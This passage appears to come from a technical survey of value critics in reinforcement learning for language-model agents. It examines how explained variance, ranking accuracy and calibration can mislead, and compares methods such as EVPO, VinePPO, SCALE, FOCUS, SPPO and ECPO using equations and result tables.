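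The same thing happens with *AUROC*, the probability that a random successful attempt gets a higher score than a random failed one. The task-only critic has an AUROC of 0.90 across all tasks and 0.50, or chance, within each task. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) notes that any predictor given only the question has an AUROC of exactly one half within a question, however high its overall AUROC.

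Real predictors have the same weakness. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) studied predictors of failure for coding agents. A measure of each issue's difficulty, with no information about the attempt, reached an overall AUROC of 0.92. Among attempts at the same issue, predictors that read the attempt scored 0.60 to 0.61, while a prediction based only on which language model made the attempt scored 0.72. Adding a predictor's score to the model's identity changed the result by −0.011, with a 95% interval from −0.024 to 0.002. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also found that predictive performance dropped sharply when it compared only answers to the same question.

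The choice of benchmarks can itself produce a good score. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), assigning every task its benchmark's average difficulty gave an AUROC of 0.806, although this method can't distinguish between tasks within the same benchmark.

A critic's ability to recognise the task is still useful for a baseline. When a policy attempts each task only once, there is no group average for judging whether a failure was expected. The critic in *S3AC* can replace that average, because its predictions before the first token follow the success rates of different tasks. In long failed answers, the average advantage was close to zero on hard tasks and strongly negative on easy ones, even though every failure had the same score.

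### What the sign of explained variance means

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *EVPO* that the sign of explained variance indicates whether a critic makes advantages less noisy than a constant baseline does. To derive this, write the outcome as $R = V + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the chance left after the prefix, and the prediction as $\hat V = V + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the critic's error. There are three variances:

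- $P_A = \text{Var}(\delta)$ is the variance of the critic's errors.
- $P_B = \text{Var}(V)$ is the variance of the true values.
- $N = \text{Var}(\epsilon)$ is the variance due to chance. Pan and colleagues call it $R$, which here already stands for the outcome.

The chance part averages zero at every prefix, so it is uncorrelated with the true value, and the outcome has variance $P_B + N$. It is also uncorrelated with the critic's error, provided that the critic hasn't trained on these outcomes. The advantage $R - \hat V = \epsilon - \delta$ therefore has variance $P_A + N$. Substituting both into the definition gives

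$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{P_A+N}{P_B+N} = \frac{P_B-P_A}{P_B+N}.$$

With a constant baseline, the advantage has variance $P_B + N$. The critic lowers this variance when $P_A < P_B$, which is exactly when explained variance is positive. For the task-only critic at the first step of the two-task example, $P_A = 0$, $P_B = 0.16$ and $N = 0.09$, so explained variance is again 0.64.

A critic's explained variance depends on which attempts we include. For example, a critic might have independent errors of variance 0.02, or a typical error of 0.14. At step 10, across all tasks, $P_B$ is 0.169 and explained variance is +0.60. Within one of the easy tasks, $P_B$ is only 0.009 and explained variance is −0.12. The critic is therefore a much better baseline than a single average for all tasks, but a worse one than the easy task's exact success rate.

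In practice, we don't know the exact success rate. The average of the other attempts in a group of $K$ estimates it with a variance of $p(1-p)/(K-1)$, as Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *Le Critique*. With eight attempts at the easy task, this adds 0.013 to the 0.009, which makes the group average slightly noisier than the critic, even though the critic's explained variance is negative.

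A constant error also has no effect on explained variance. The inflated critic scores as well as the perfect one, but all its advantages are 0.3 too low. The noise in policy updates depends on the average squared advantage. When the advantage is $R - \hat V$, this average is the Brier score, which is 0.135 for the inflated critic and 0.090 for the task-only critic. The inflated critic therefore makes updates noisier than the task-only critic does, unless the training code subtracts the average advantage first.

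### Switching the critic on and off

Pan and colleagues turned the result into a training method, also called EVPO. For each task, it calculates explained variance from the current group of attempts. It uses the critic as the baseline if explained variance is positive, and the group's average outcome if not.

One experiment tested whether a bad critic harms the policy. A policy and critic were first trained on FrozenLake until performance levelled off. Training then continued for 150 steps with random noise added to the critic's predictions. The noise had standard deviations of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, compared with an average prediction of about 0.5. Performance fell as the noise grew, and collapsed completely at a standard deviation of 10.

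This is good evidence that critic errors cause the damage, but it doesn't show that the tipping point is at zero, because noise of 1 already makes explained variance clearly negative and noise of 10 lowers it to several hundred below zero. A better test varied the switching threshold from −0.2 to 0.2 on two tasks, and zero gave the best results on both.

The main experiments covered FrozenLake, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a simulated online shop and competition mathematics. The table shows each method's best success rate on 32 validation tasks, with 16 attempts per task.

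| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.5% | 33.2% |
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

EVPO beat both methods on every task, although its lead in mathematics was small for a set of 32 problems. On three of them it used the critic more often as training went on, as we would expect if the critic was improving.

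Pan and colleagues prove that the switching rule never gives noisier advantages than the better of the two baselines, but the proof holds only if the rule uses the true explained variance. An estimate from a small group can have the wrong sign. A critic whose predictions vary slightly and at random will get a positive estimate about half the time.

EVPO also uses the same outcomes to choose the baseline and to compute the update, which can bias the update. Venkatraman and colleagues' method avoids this by mixing the critic's estimate with the average outcome of the other attempts, in proportions fitted to earlier batches. The critic's final weight was largest on Sudoku, even though training with the critic alone had gone worst there. They suspect the critic harmed training early on, when it was still inaccurate, so explained variance at the end of training may be a poor measure of how much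 a critic helped.

### Ranking actions

Ranking accuracy is the most direct test of a critic that an agent uses to choose between actions. It compares actions from the same prefix, so a critic can't score well just by recognising the task. But it ignores the level of the predictions, and it counts a mistake between actions whose values differ by 0.001 as heavily as one between actions whose values differ by 0.4.

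Noise in the reference values lowers the score here too. Suppose two actions have values near 0.5 that differ by 0.05, and we decide which is better by running 50 continuations from each. We will pick the better action about 69% of the time, so a perfect critic would score about 69%, and a critic that is right 80% of the time would score about 61%.

Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues (2026) built *QVal* to compare methods for scoring an agent's steps without training a policy with each one. It checks whether a method's scores rank actions in the same order as their $Q$-values under a strong reference policy. They ran more than 1,200 evaluations, covering 21 methods, four environments and six open-weight models. Simply prompting a model for a score consistently beat recent, more elaborate methods.

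Such a test takes much less compute than a training run, and differences in training setups can't affect it. However, a critic that correctly values the current policy's chances can lose points wherever the stronger policy would do better with a different action. The order of the scores also doesn't show whether they would make a good baseline.

### The winner's score is too high

An agent that takes the action with the highest prediction tends to pick an overestimate, as with the maximum in Q-learning. This is called *selection error*. If 16 actions are equally good and their prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest prediction is too high by about 0.18 on average. With 64 actions, it is too high by about 0.23.

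Ordinary calibration tests can miss this because they cover all predictions, while the agent acts only on the highest of each set. If true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, overestimates and underestimates cancel within each bin, so the same critic looks well calibrated except near 0 and 1.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several equally good actions loses the agent nothing, but believing that score does harm, for example if the agent uses it as a training target or stops because success seems likely. If one of the 16 actions really is better by 0.05, the agent will choose it only about 14% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice. Fresh continuations from the chosen action give an unbiased estimate of its value.

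Selection error also affects published results. A paper that tests many checkpoints and reports the best will tend to overstate that checkpoint's performance unless it retests the checkpoint on new attempts. The success rates in the EVPO table are maxima of this kind, though this applies to all the trained methods.

### A reporting template

Reporting a critic's error separately for early and late steps is useful because an average over all steps can hide the difference between them. *ARCO* (2026), which scores the steps of agents that search for information, found that the score of the final action largely predicted whether the answer was right, while the scores of earlier searches barely did.

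For each range of remaining horizon, such as 1–10, 11–30, 31–100 and more than 100 steps, a report could give the following:

| What to report | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| RMS value error and average signed error | Continuations by the current policy from random prefixes, with the reference noise subtracted from the squared error |
| Explained variance within tasks | Several attempts at each task, measured separately from differences between tasks |
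| Ranking accuracy | Pairs of actions from the same prefix, alongside their typical difference in value and the score a perfect critic would get |
| Value gained by following the critic | Success rate after the critic's choice minus the average over all candidates, using fresh continuations |
| 95% confidence intervals | Repeated resampling of whole tasks, since prefixes from the same task are not independent |

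A natural baseline is a predictor that uses only each task's success rate. That rate should come from a separate set of attempts, because leaving out only the attempt being scored makes the predictor rank a task's failures above its successes. For example, if two of four attempts succeed, each success gets a rate of 1/3 from the other three attempts, while each failure gets 2/3.

With one pair of actions from each of 400 tasks, the confidence interval for ranking accuracy is about ±5 percentage points. At 50 continuations per action, each range needs 40,000 continuations. They also measure the average difference in success rate between the critic's choice and the other action to within about 0.01. Noise in the reference values averages out of this difference over many pairs, but it biases ranking accuracy towards 50% however many pairs we test.

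## Measured accuracy near to and far from the outcome

Few groups have compared a language-model critic with true values at different distances from the outcome, and their results seem to conflict. Critics made larger errors late in a solution in mathematics, but did worse far from the end in multi-step agent tasks. A third group trained a much larger critic for agents and reported a good overall fit, but did not report how the fit varied with distance.

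### The reference measurement

The reference values again come from running many continuations from a saved prefix. For a mathematics problem, this only requires feeding the same text back to the model. For an agent, the environment must also return to the same state, which is easy in a simulated game and harder on a machine that uses outside services.

With 256 continuations, a common choice, the average has a standard error of at most 0.03. If a prediction counts as correct when it is within 0.05 of the average, a perfect critic would be correct about 88% of the time when the true value is 0.5, and almost always when it is 0.1 or 0.9.

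### A critic that fits well and ranks poorly

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) measured this in two language models, RhoMath with 1.1 billion parameters and DeepSeekMath with 7 billion. They trained both with PPO on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, with answers of up to 1,024 tokens. They divided each solution into steps of roughly a sentence and ran 256 continuations from each step.

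For the larger model on MATH, the share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of the reference started low and gradually rose to 65%. The critic often gave high values to solutions almost certain to fail and low values to ones almost certain to succeed.

Averages of just nine continuations were within 0.05 of the reference 70–90% of the time, which is possible only if many steps had values near 0 or 1. At a true value of 0.5, the closest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9, and both are off by more than 0.05. At least half of the steps must have had nearly certain outcomes, so the critic's estimates were inaccurate in many cases that should have been easy.

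The critic's explained variance was high, between 0.7 and 0.9, which Kazemnejad and colleagues took as a sign that it was well trained. They calculated it against the averages over continuations, which removes most of the randomness in single outcomes, and they pooled different problems. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, the critic that recognised only the task would score 0.78 on this measure, even though it can't rank actions.

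The ranking test gave similar results. The policy proposed five next steps from the same point, and the critic was correct if it gave its highest prediction to the step with the highest reference value. For most of training, its accuracy was little better than the 20% expected from guessing. Estimating each step's value from nine continuations identified the best step with high accuracy. However, the comparison favors this method if ties count as correct, because nine continuations often all succeed or all fail, so steps can tie.

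Wang and colleagues found that their standard critics did poorly even on larger changes in value, where noise in the reference values is less likely to push a good critic's score towards chance. On changes with a signal-to-noise ratio above 1, the critics predicted the direction correctly about 51% of the time, hardly better than on all changes.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also plotted average absolute error against position in the solution. The critic's error grew as the solution went on, while the error of the nine-continuation averages shrank because the outcome became more certain. They suggest that the critic memorised the early steps, which resemble its training data, and failed to generalise to the more varied later ones.

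### Replacing the critic with continuations

VinePPO removes the critic and uses the nine-continuation averages during training. The advantage of a step is the average after it minus the average before it, and every token in the step gets the same advantage. On both models and both sets of problems, VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO, and the gap was wider on MATH than on the easier GSM8K.

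The extra continuations make each update slower but more effective. On MATH, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates with the 7-billion-parameter model and nine times fewer with the smaller one. Kazemnejad and colleagues report that it reached that accuracy 1.51 times faster with the larger model and 3.0 times faster with the smaller one. Their average times per update agree with the first figure but not the second. For the smaller model, updates averaged 380 seconds with VinePPO and 80 with PPO, which would make VinePPO only 1.9 times faster.

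This improvement doesn't measure how much the critic's errors hurt PPO, because VinePPO also uses many more outcomes. The PPO runs used $\lambda = 1$, so each advantage was the outcome minus the critic's prediction. At a value of 0.5, this advantage has a variance of 0.25 even if the critic is perfect. VinePPO's advantage is the difference between two averages of nine continuations each, which has a sampling variance of only $2 \times 0.25/9 = 0.056$ at that value. The same version of PPO with a perfect critic would therefore still have had noisier advantages there than VinePPO.

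Nine continuations are still too few to judge most single steps. In one of the paper's examples, where the model adds 2 to a fraction, two routine lines of algebra get advantages of −0.3 and +0.4, though Kazemnejad and colleagues note that neither line is really wrong or insightful. With nine continuations at each point, the standard error of such a difference can be 0.24, so both values may be mostly noise. Training still worked with a single continuation per point, and accuracy rose with three and again with nine.

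### Agents at three distances

Liu and colleagues tested an ordinary PPO critic on two agent tasks, ALFWorld and the simulated shop WebShop. They sorted prefixes of attempts into near, middle and far thirds by the number of steps left. From each prefix they sampled several actions, ran several continuations after each, and checked how often the critic's ranking of a pair of actions matched the order given by the continuations' results.

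On both tasks, explained variance fell steadily from the near third to the far third. Ordering accuracy also fell, and in the far third it approached the 50% expected from guessing. During training, ordering accuracy improved overall, but unevenly, while the critic's loss fell and then rose.

Some of the decline in ranking accuracy would appear even with a perfect critic, because the reference order is less reliable where outcomes are less predictable. Liu and colleagues don't report what a perfect critic would have scored at each distance, so it is unclear how much of the decline comes from the critic's errors.

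The way they sorted the prefixes may also affect the measured accuracy. A prefix can be far from the end only if the attempt is long, and long attempts often fail. If nearly all attempts in the far third fail, there is little variation in outcome for a critic to explain. In WebShop, a far prefix may also be only five or six steps from the outcome, because the final policies finished attempts in about seven steps on average.

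### Predicting success separately

To improve the critic, Liu and colleagues gave it a second output. One output, or "head", still predicts the total reward. The other predicts $p_t$, the probability that the agent will complete the task, and learns from the 0/1 result with a cross-entropy loss. Their method, SCALE, turns changes in this probability into a second advantage:

$$\hat A^S_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda_S^{\,l}\,(p_{t+l+1}-p_{t+l}),$$

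where $T$ is the number of steps in the attempt and the actual result replaces the last prediction, $p_T$. SCALE multiplies this advantage by a reliability weight and a constant, and adds it to the ordinary one.

The weight is the product of two scores, each limited to between 0 and 1. One is the explained variance of the success predictions. The other measures how much better their Brier score is than that of a constant prediction. If the predictions have the right average, the two scores are the same, so an explained variance of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.25. But the method calculates one weight for the whole batch, so it doesn't give less weight to predictions far from the end, where the paper found the critic least reliable.

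With a 7-billion-parameter model, SCALE completed 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 80.4% and 68.7% for PPO. The best competing methods reached 94.5% and 79.7%. SCALE also had the highest success rate on ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, with 66.5% against 64.3% for the next best method. But ScienceWorld's success criterion is loose, because an attempt that runs out of steps can count as a success if it has earned any points.

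Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the method and tested what remained on BFCL-v4, where agents must call functions correctly, and AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter model's average score over four attempts per task.

| Version | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full SCALE | 51.75 | 49.12 |
| No reliability weight | 48.00 | 45.83 |
| Success head trained, but not used for credit | 46.25 | 43.97 |
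| No success head | 43.25 | 39.91 |
| Credit only for the immediate change in $p_t$ | 39.75 | 31.14 |
| No reward head | 29.75 | 20.18 |
| Ordinary PPO | 36.25 | 26.68 |

Crediting an action only with the next change in predicted success worked worse than giving no credit for success, as we would expect if single-step changes in the critic's predictions are mostly error. The full version also counts later changes, including the final change from the last prediction to the true result.

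The success head accounts for only part of the improvement over PPO. Without it, SCALE still scores 7 points more than PPO on BFCL-v4 and 13 points more on AppWorld. It is unclear why the success head helps on BFCL-v4, where the reward is already 0 or 1 and both heads therefore predict the same quantity, apart from discounting. The gain may come from the different loss or from combining two estimates. SCALE's critic had higher explained variance than PPO's on all five benchmarks, but the split by distance covers only the ordinary PPO critic, so it is unknown whether the far third improved.

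### A critic with 122 billion parameters

*T1* provides the strongest evidence that a critic can work well on long agent tasks. Its policy is a language model with 122 billion parameters that operates a Linux terminal, sometimes for more than 300 tool calls in one task. The critic is a second model of the same size. Each task gets only one attempt per update, so there is no group average and the critic is the only baseline.

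The critic's starting point made a large difference. In a run that started with an untrained critic, explained variance began at −33.6 and was negative in 30 of the 58 recorded updates. Before the main run, the researchers trained the critic for one pass over about 14,600 other tasks, along with a policy they then discarded. In that run, explained variance was never negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

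The two runs also used different tasks and rewards. The first gave 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise. The main run gave credit for each test that passed,

$$r = \frac{\text{number of tests passed}}{20},$$

so the critic was predicting an expected test count instead of a probability of success. The agent still received this reward only once, at the end. It gives more information about each attempt, but no direct information about which step helped.

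A reward based on test counts can also make high explained variance easier to reach, because tasks have different numbers of tests. Suppose half the tasks have 4 tests, half have 16, and the agent passes each test with probability 0.5. A critic that predicts reward from the number of tests alone has an explained variance of 0.78 if the tests pass or fail independently, and 0.21 if all the tests in a task pass or fail together. The real tasks had a median of 4 tests and a maximum of about 35, so part of the critic's explained variance of 0.71–0.86 may come from predicting higher rewards for tasks with more tests.

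Training attempts were also much shorter than the maximum, averaging about 10 tool calls at the start of the main run and 21 at the end. Since *T1* calculates explained variance over all tokens and tasks together, the result doesn't show how accurate the critic was 100 or 300 calls before the outcome.

### What the larger critic did for the policy

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks, the policy solved 49.4% before reinforcement learning and 64.0% at its best checkpoint, after 110 updates. The researchers tested a checkpoint every ten updates and reported the highest score, which probably overstates the gain somewhat. The score reached 56.2% after ten updates and then stayed between 55.1% and 57.3% until update 60.

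*T1* notes that the later increases came when explained variance was highest, and infers that the largest improvements needed a well-calibrated critic. But the largest increase between consecutive tests, 6.8 points, came in the first ten updates.

An earlier run with the 0/1 reward reached 47.2%. It started from a weaker model, which scored 43.8%, and also differed in its tasks and in a technique for keeping training consistent with text generation. *T1* acknowledges that no run isolates the effect of the reward, so the improvement to 64.0% can't be credited to test counts alone or to the critic alone.

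GRPO is a closer comparison because it used the same tasks, reward and computing budget. It scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 updates, while PPO scored 56.2% after 10, a lead of four tasks out of 89. GRPO needs several attempts at each task, so it trains on fewer different tasks per update, and it must wait for the slowest attempt in each group. Two early checkpoints are too few to tell whether GRPO would have stayed behind.

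A better critic did not always produce a better policy. In the 27-billion-parameter trial runs, the higher critic learning rate made explained variance turn positive at update 30 instead of 50, but the policy's reward stayed flat. *T1* attributes this to the tasks and the reward. If an agent makes progress on a hard task but still scores 0, even a critic that predicts the score perfectly can't reveal that progress. This was one reason the researchers turned to the training data and the reward.

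### Late errors and distant errors

The mathematics and agent results use different measures, so they conflict less than they appear to. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured absolute error, while Liu and colleagues measured explained variance and ranking. A single critic can have both a larger absolute error late in an attempt and a lower explained variance early on.

For example, suppose a 100-step task has a success rate of 0.5 and its steps contribute equally. Suppose also that the critic's prediction moves half as far from 0.5 as the true value does, plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1.

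| Steps completed | Spread of true values (standard deviation) | RMS error | Explained variance of true values | Explained variance of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 90 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Early on, the true values are close together, so even a nearly constant prediction can't be far off. Later they spread towards 0 and 1, and a critic that lags behind them makes larger errors. It also explains more of the variation, because the true values vary more. The flat predictions that Li and colleagues found would make the error grow in this way, as would the value curves in *SPPO* (2026), which hardly separate right answers from wrong ones until the last few tokens.

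*The Variance of Thought* (2026) analyses a more extreme case, similar to the combination lock, in which one wrong choice makes success impossible. Far from the end, a critic can have a tiny absolute error and still be unable to tell the right choice from the wrong one. At the last step, the right choice has a value of 1 and the wrong one has a value of 0.

Different measures probably don't explain everything, though. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) used 256 continuations per prefix to test a PPO critic on the mathematics problems it was trained on. The critic's mean squared error generally grew as the answer went on, reaching about 0.15, or a typical error of about 0.39, at the last position tested. Even there, close to the outcome, its accuracy at picking the best option was only about 15%, on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect.

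The memorisation that Kazemnejad and colleagues propose could contribute to the pattern. Their training made 64 attempts at each problem, so the critic saw many outcomes for every problem's opening but usually only one for any particular later prefix. The results in *Privy to the Foil* fit this explanation but don't test it, because they include no comparison with new problems. If memorisation is the cause, the critic's early errors should be clearly larger on problems it hasn't trained on.

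The two groups also used different units of distance. A mathematical step is a sentence or less, and its position is measured as a fraction of the solution. An agent's step is a command and the environment's response, and its distance from the end is the number of commands left. The first step of a five-step attempt would be early by the first measure but might be near the end by the second. Neither group sorted its prefixes by both measures.

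Pooling tasks can raise explained variance, but it doesn't by itself explain why absolute error grows late in a solution. Liu et al. and *T1* also pooled tasks, so neither result shows how well the critic's estimates track progress within one task.

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* suggests that the middle of an attempt is the hardest part to predict, because outcomes are very noisy early and nearly settled late. It measured squared error in the first, middle and last thirds of attempts, using eight continuations from each point to estimate the reference value. With so few continuations, the reference values are noisy, especially where the outcome is least settled. A comparison between thirds would need to subtract this noise to show where the critic itself is least accurate.

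## Methods that extend a critic's reach

Several methods try to improve value estimates for steps far from the outcome. Critics that reason in text can use more computation, and checks partway through an attempt shorten the distance between a step and the evidence about it. Other methods collect more outcomes from intermediate states, reduce the number of values to learn, or use information that the outcome doesn't contain.

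### More outcomes from intermediate states

VinePPO addresses the shortage of outcomes by running more continuations from saved states. It runs nine per state, which gives the estimated difference in value between two states a standard error of 0.24 at $p = 0.5$. Reducing this to 0.05, the typical effect of one step in a 100-step attempt, takes 200 continuations per state. Scoring all 100 steps of one attempt would then take 20,000 continuations of about 50 steps each, or roughly a million agent steps. Even nine continuations per state take about 45,000 steps, so it matters which states we run them from.

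*FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic's apparent mistakes to decide where to run more continuations. Its agents can hold only a limited amount of text, so when an agent's history gets too long, the agent replaces it with notes and continues from them. FOCUS estimates the value of the agent's state at each of these points. It saves the environment together with the notes so that it can restart the agent from there.

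The value of a saved state is a blend of the critic's prediction and the continuations:

$$\tilde V(s) = \frac{\kappa\hat V(s) + n\bar G(s)}{\kappa+n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of continuations that start at $s$, and $\bar G(s)$ is their average result. If a continuation passes through another saved state, its result is the blended value of that state. Jiang and colleagues set $\kappa = 1$, so the critic's prediction counts as much as one continuation.

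That weight may be too low for a good critic. If a critic is typically off by $e$ and the continuations give full outcomes, the best weight is about $p(1-p)/e^2$. For $e = 0.2$, this is about 6 at $p = 0.5$ and 1.2 at $p = 0.05$.

To choose the next state, FOCUS estimates how quickly one more continuation would reduce the squared error of the blend. With $N$ outcomes so far, an estimated squared critic error $\hat e^2$ and an estimated outcome variance $\hat\sigma^2$, the score is

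$$g = \frac{2\kappa^2\hat e^2 + (N-\kappa)\hat\sigma^2}{(\kappa+N)^3}.$$

If the critic predicts 0.95 and the only attempt through that state fails, the score is 0.077, compared with 0.002 after a success. FOCUS is therefore much more likely to return to the state after a failure. A prediction of 0.5 gives a score of 0.031 after either outcome, so FOCUS can spend continuations on a state where the critic is already right but the outcome is uncertain.

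The averages $\bar G$ are the critic's training targets. The advantage for everything the agent wrote between two consecutive saved states is the change in blended value from the first state to the second.

Jiang and colleagues tested FOCUS on searching a fixed collection of documents (BrowseComp-Plus), applying legal and airline rules to cases (DeonticBench), and finding the files that a code change must modify (LocBench). The table shows accuracy in percent.

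| Test and policy size | GRPO | VinePPO | FOCUS | FOCUS minus GRPO (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, 9B | 48.2 | 46.6 | 55.4 | +7.2 (2.4 to 12.1) |
| DeonticBench, 9B | 52.4 | 49.4 | 56.5 | +4.1 (0.6 to 7.7) |
| DeonticBench, 27B | 74.3 | 74.9 | 76.3 | +2.0 (−1.2 to 5.3) |
| LocBench, first file named, 9B | 70.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 | +2.3 (−1.2 to 8.1) |
| LocBench, first five files, 9B | 80.5 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 0.0 (−2.3 to 2.3) |

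Only the first two intervals exclude zero. The intervals come from resampling the test questions, so they don't account for differences between training runs. All three methods could generate the same amount of text per training step, but FOCUS also had to train a critic and used an extra GPU to run it.

The VinePPO baseline was weak because it had only one continuation per state instead of nine. At $p = 0.5$, the difference between two single outcomes has a standard error of 0.71, so we can't tell from this comparison how FOCUS would do against VinePPO with a larger budget.

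On DeonticBench, choosing states at random lowered the 9B model's score from 56.5% to 52.7%. A rule that selects states likely to produce both successes and failures scored 55.9%. That rule and FOCUS rank states in the same order after a single outcome if they use the same predictions, so we would expect similar scores.

### Step scorers trained on continuations

Continuations can also be used to train a scorer that can then evaluate new attempts without further continuations. *Math-Shepherd* (2024), an early example from mathematics, samples several continuations from each step of a solution. It labels the step either by whether any continuation reaches the right answer or by the fraction that do.

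A label that is positive if any of eight continuations succeeds can be very noisy. A step with success probability $p$ gets a positive label with probability $1-(1-p)^8$. If the policy recovers from a mistake 10% of the time, the mistaken step gets a positive label 57% of the time. A correct step on a hard problem, with a success probability of 5%, gets a negative label 66% of the time. The share of continuations that succeed is an unbiased estimate of the value, but it is still noisy with only eight continuations.

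This helps explain why, in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues' continuation-trained model was much worse at finding mistakes than the model trained on human labels. They got better results by keeping only solutions for which the continuations and a language-model judge agreed on where the first mistake was.

That filter suits a model that has to find mistakes, but it is less clearly good for a value critic because it can remove cases where value and correctness differ, such as a mistake that the policy reliably repairs. Like any critic, a trained scorer goes out of date as the policy improves, and updating it requires new labels from more continuations.

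### One value per turn

An agent's turn (one command and the reasoning before it) can contain thousands of tokens. A turn-level critic estimates one value for the whole turn. If it bootstraps, it needs far fewer rounds of estimation than a token-level critic, but it has no more outcomes to learn from.

In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of critic on mathematics problems, using a 30-billion-parameter model that could run Python code. One turn-level version averaged the critic's predictions over all the tokens in a turn, and another used only the prediction at the last token. Both versions gave every token in the turn the same advantage.

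| Critic, after 400 training steps | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-level, average | 85.8% | 60.5% |
| Turn-level, last token | 87.3% | 62.8% |
| Token-level | 89.8% | 66.8% |

The experiment may not have given turn-level critics much chance to help. In the main setup the critic learned from full outcomes ($\lambda = 1$), so there was no chain of estimates to shorten. The turns also contained long mathematical arguments, and giving every part of a long argument the same credit probably does more harm than doing so for a short command in a household game.

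Token-level critics have a different problem, which is how to handle text that the environment wrote. Hou and colleagues skip this text when they calculate advantages, and connect the value at the end of one action directly to the value at the start of the next. They argue that this filters out randomness in the environment's feedback, but the value at the start of the next action already depends on that feedback. If the repair agent runs a test and happens to get a helpful error message, the command that ran the test still gets credit for the luck.

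### One value per task

*SPPO* reduces the number of values to one per task. Its critic sees only the prompt and predicts the probability of success before the policy has written anything. Every token in the answer then gets the same advantage:

$$\hat A = R - \hat V(s_0).$$

The motivation comes from plots of an ordinary PPO critic's predictions on ten randomly chosen mathematics problems. The curves for right and wrong answers mostly overlapped until the last few tokens. The plots don't include value estimates from continuations, so we can't tell whether the critic missed real differences or both answers were equally promising until late. Elsewhere, measurements with continuations showed sharp changes in value that a critic missed, so it is plausible that this critic missed real differences too.

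The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Method | 1.5B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 52.5% |
| PPO | 44.1% | 56.4% |
| GRPO, eight attempts per problem | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| SPPO | 48.1% | 58.1% |
| SPPO with a 1.5B critic | – | 58.6% |

SPPO performs slightly better than GRPO, but its bigger advantage is speed, because it needs only one attempt per problem. The paper reports that SPPO matched GRPO's best performance 5.9 times faster. Using the smaller critic with the 7B policy also cut memory use by 12.8%.

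*SPPO* attributes PPO's poor results partly to the difficulty of passing a reward back through thousands of tokens. But the PPO runs used $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, which puts the outcome directly into every token's advantage. The critic's loss function doesn't explain why PPO did worse than SPPO either, since PPO remained unstable when its critic used SPPO's cross-entropy loss.

In a 100-step attempt with $p = 0.5$ and steps that contribute equally, a perfect value for the prompt gives an average squared advantage of 0.25. A perfect critic of every prefix would lower it to about 0.125 if each advantage were still the outcome minus the prediction, and to 0.0025 if each advantage were instead the change in value over one step. So by giving every step equal credit, SPPO at most doubles the average squared advantage compared with PPO at $\lambda = 1$, but it gives up the much larger reduction that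 accurate values in the middle of an attempt would allow.

SPPO also rewards reading an irrelevant file as much as fixing the bug, and this undeserved credit averages out only over many attempts.

The critic's values for prompts were also fairly rough. Over 200 prompts, they had a correlation of 0.64 with the success rate in 64 attempts. The critic predicted about 0.5 for prompts that the policy almost never solved. Each failure on such a prompt then lowers the probability of everything the policy wrote, although hardly any of it could have changed the result.

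### Comparing attempts without a critic

GRPO has no critic to get wrong, but it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same score. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight contains any success only 7.7% of the time. It takes 69 attempts to have an even chance of seeing one. When exactly one of eight attempts succeeds, every step in it gets an advantage of +2.6 and every step in the others gets −0.4.

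An extension called GiGPO can give different credit to different steps. It finds states that several attempts at the same task passed through and compares how those attempts scored from there. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* that this comparison often rests on very little evidence. In their example, eight attempts in ALFWorld reach the same state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. The eighth takes action B and also succeeds. Without discounting, GiGPO gives B an advantage of +0.38, while A's average is −0.05. But B was tried only once, so it might well be the worse action.

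Lopsided comparisons became more common during training as the policy settled on preferred actions. The share of states where at least one action was sampled more than once rose from 9% to 28%, and other actions in those states may have been sampled only once.

Their method, ECPO, makes two corrections. It first moves each action's average score towards the average for the state, and moves it further when the action has fewer samples. It then multiplies the credit by a weight that is low when scores vary mostly among attempts that took the same action. If $B_s$ is the variance between actions and $W_s$ the variance within them, the weight for a state with $n_s$ samples is approximately

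$$\tanh\left(\frac{n_s}{2}\right)\frac{B_s}{B_s+W_s}.$$

In the example, the first correction lowers B's average from 1.00 to 0.92 and leaves A's at about 0.86. But ECPO then rescales the differences to a standard size, so B's advantage is +1.34, higher than under GiGPO. Nearly all the protection here comes from the second correction, a weight of only 0.02 that reduces the advantage to 0.03.

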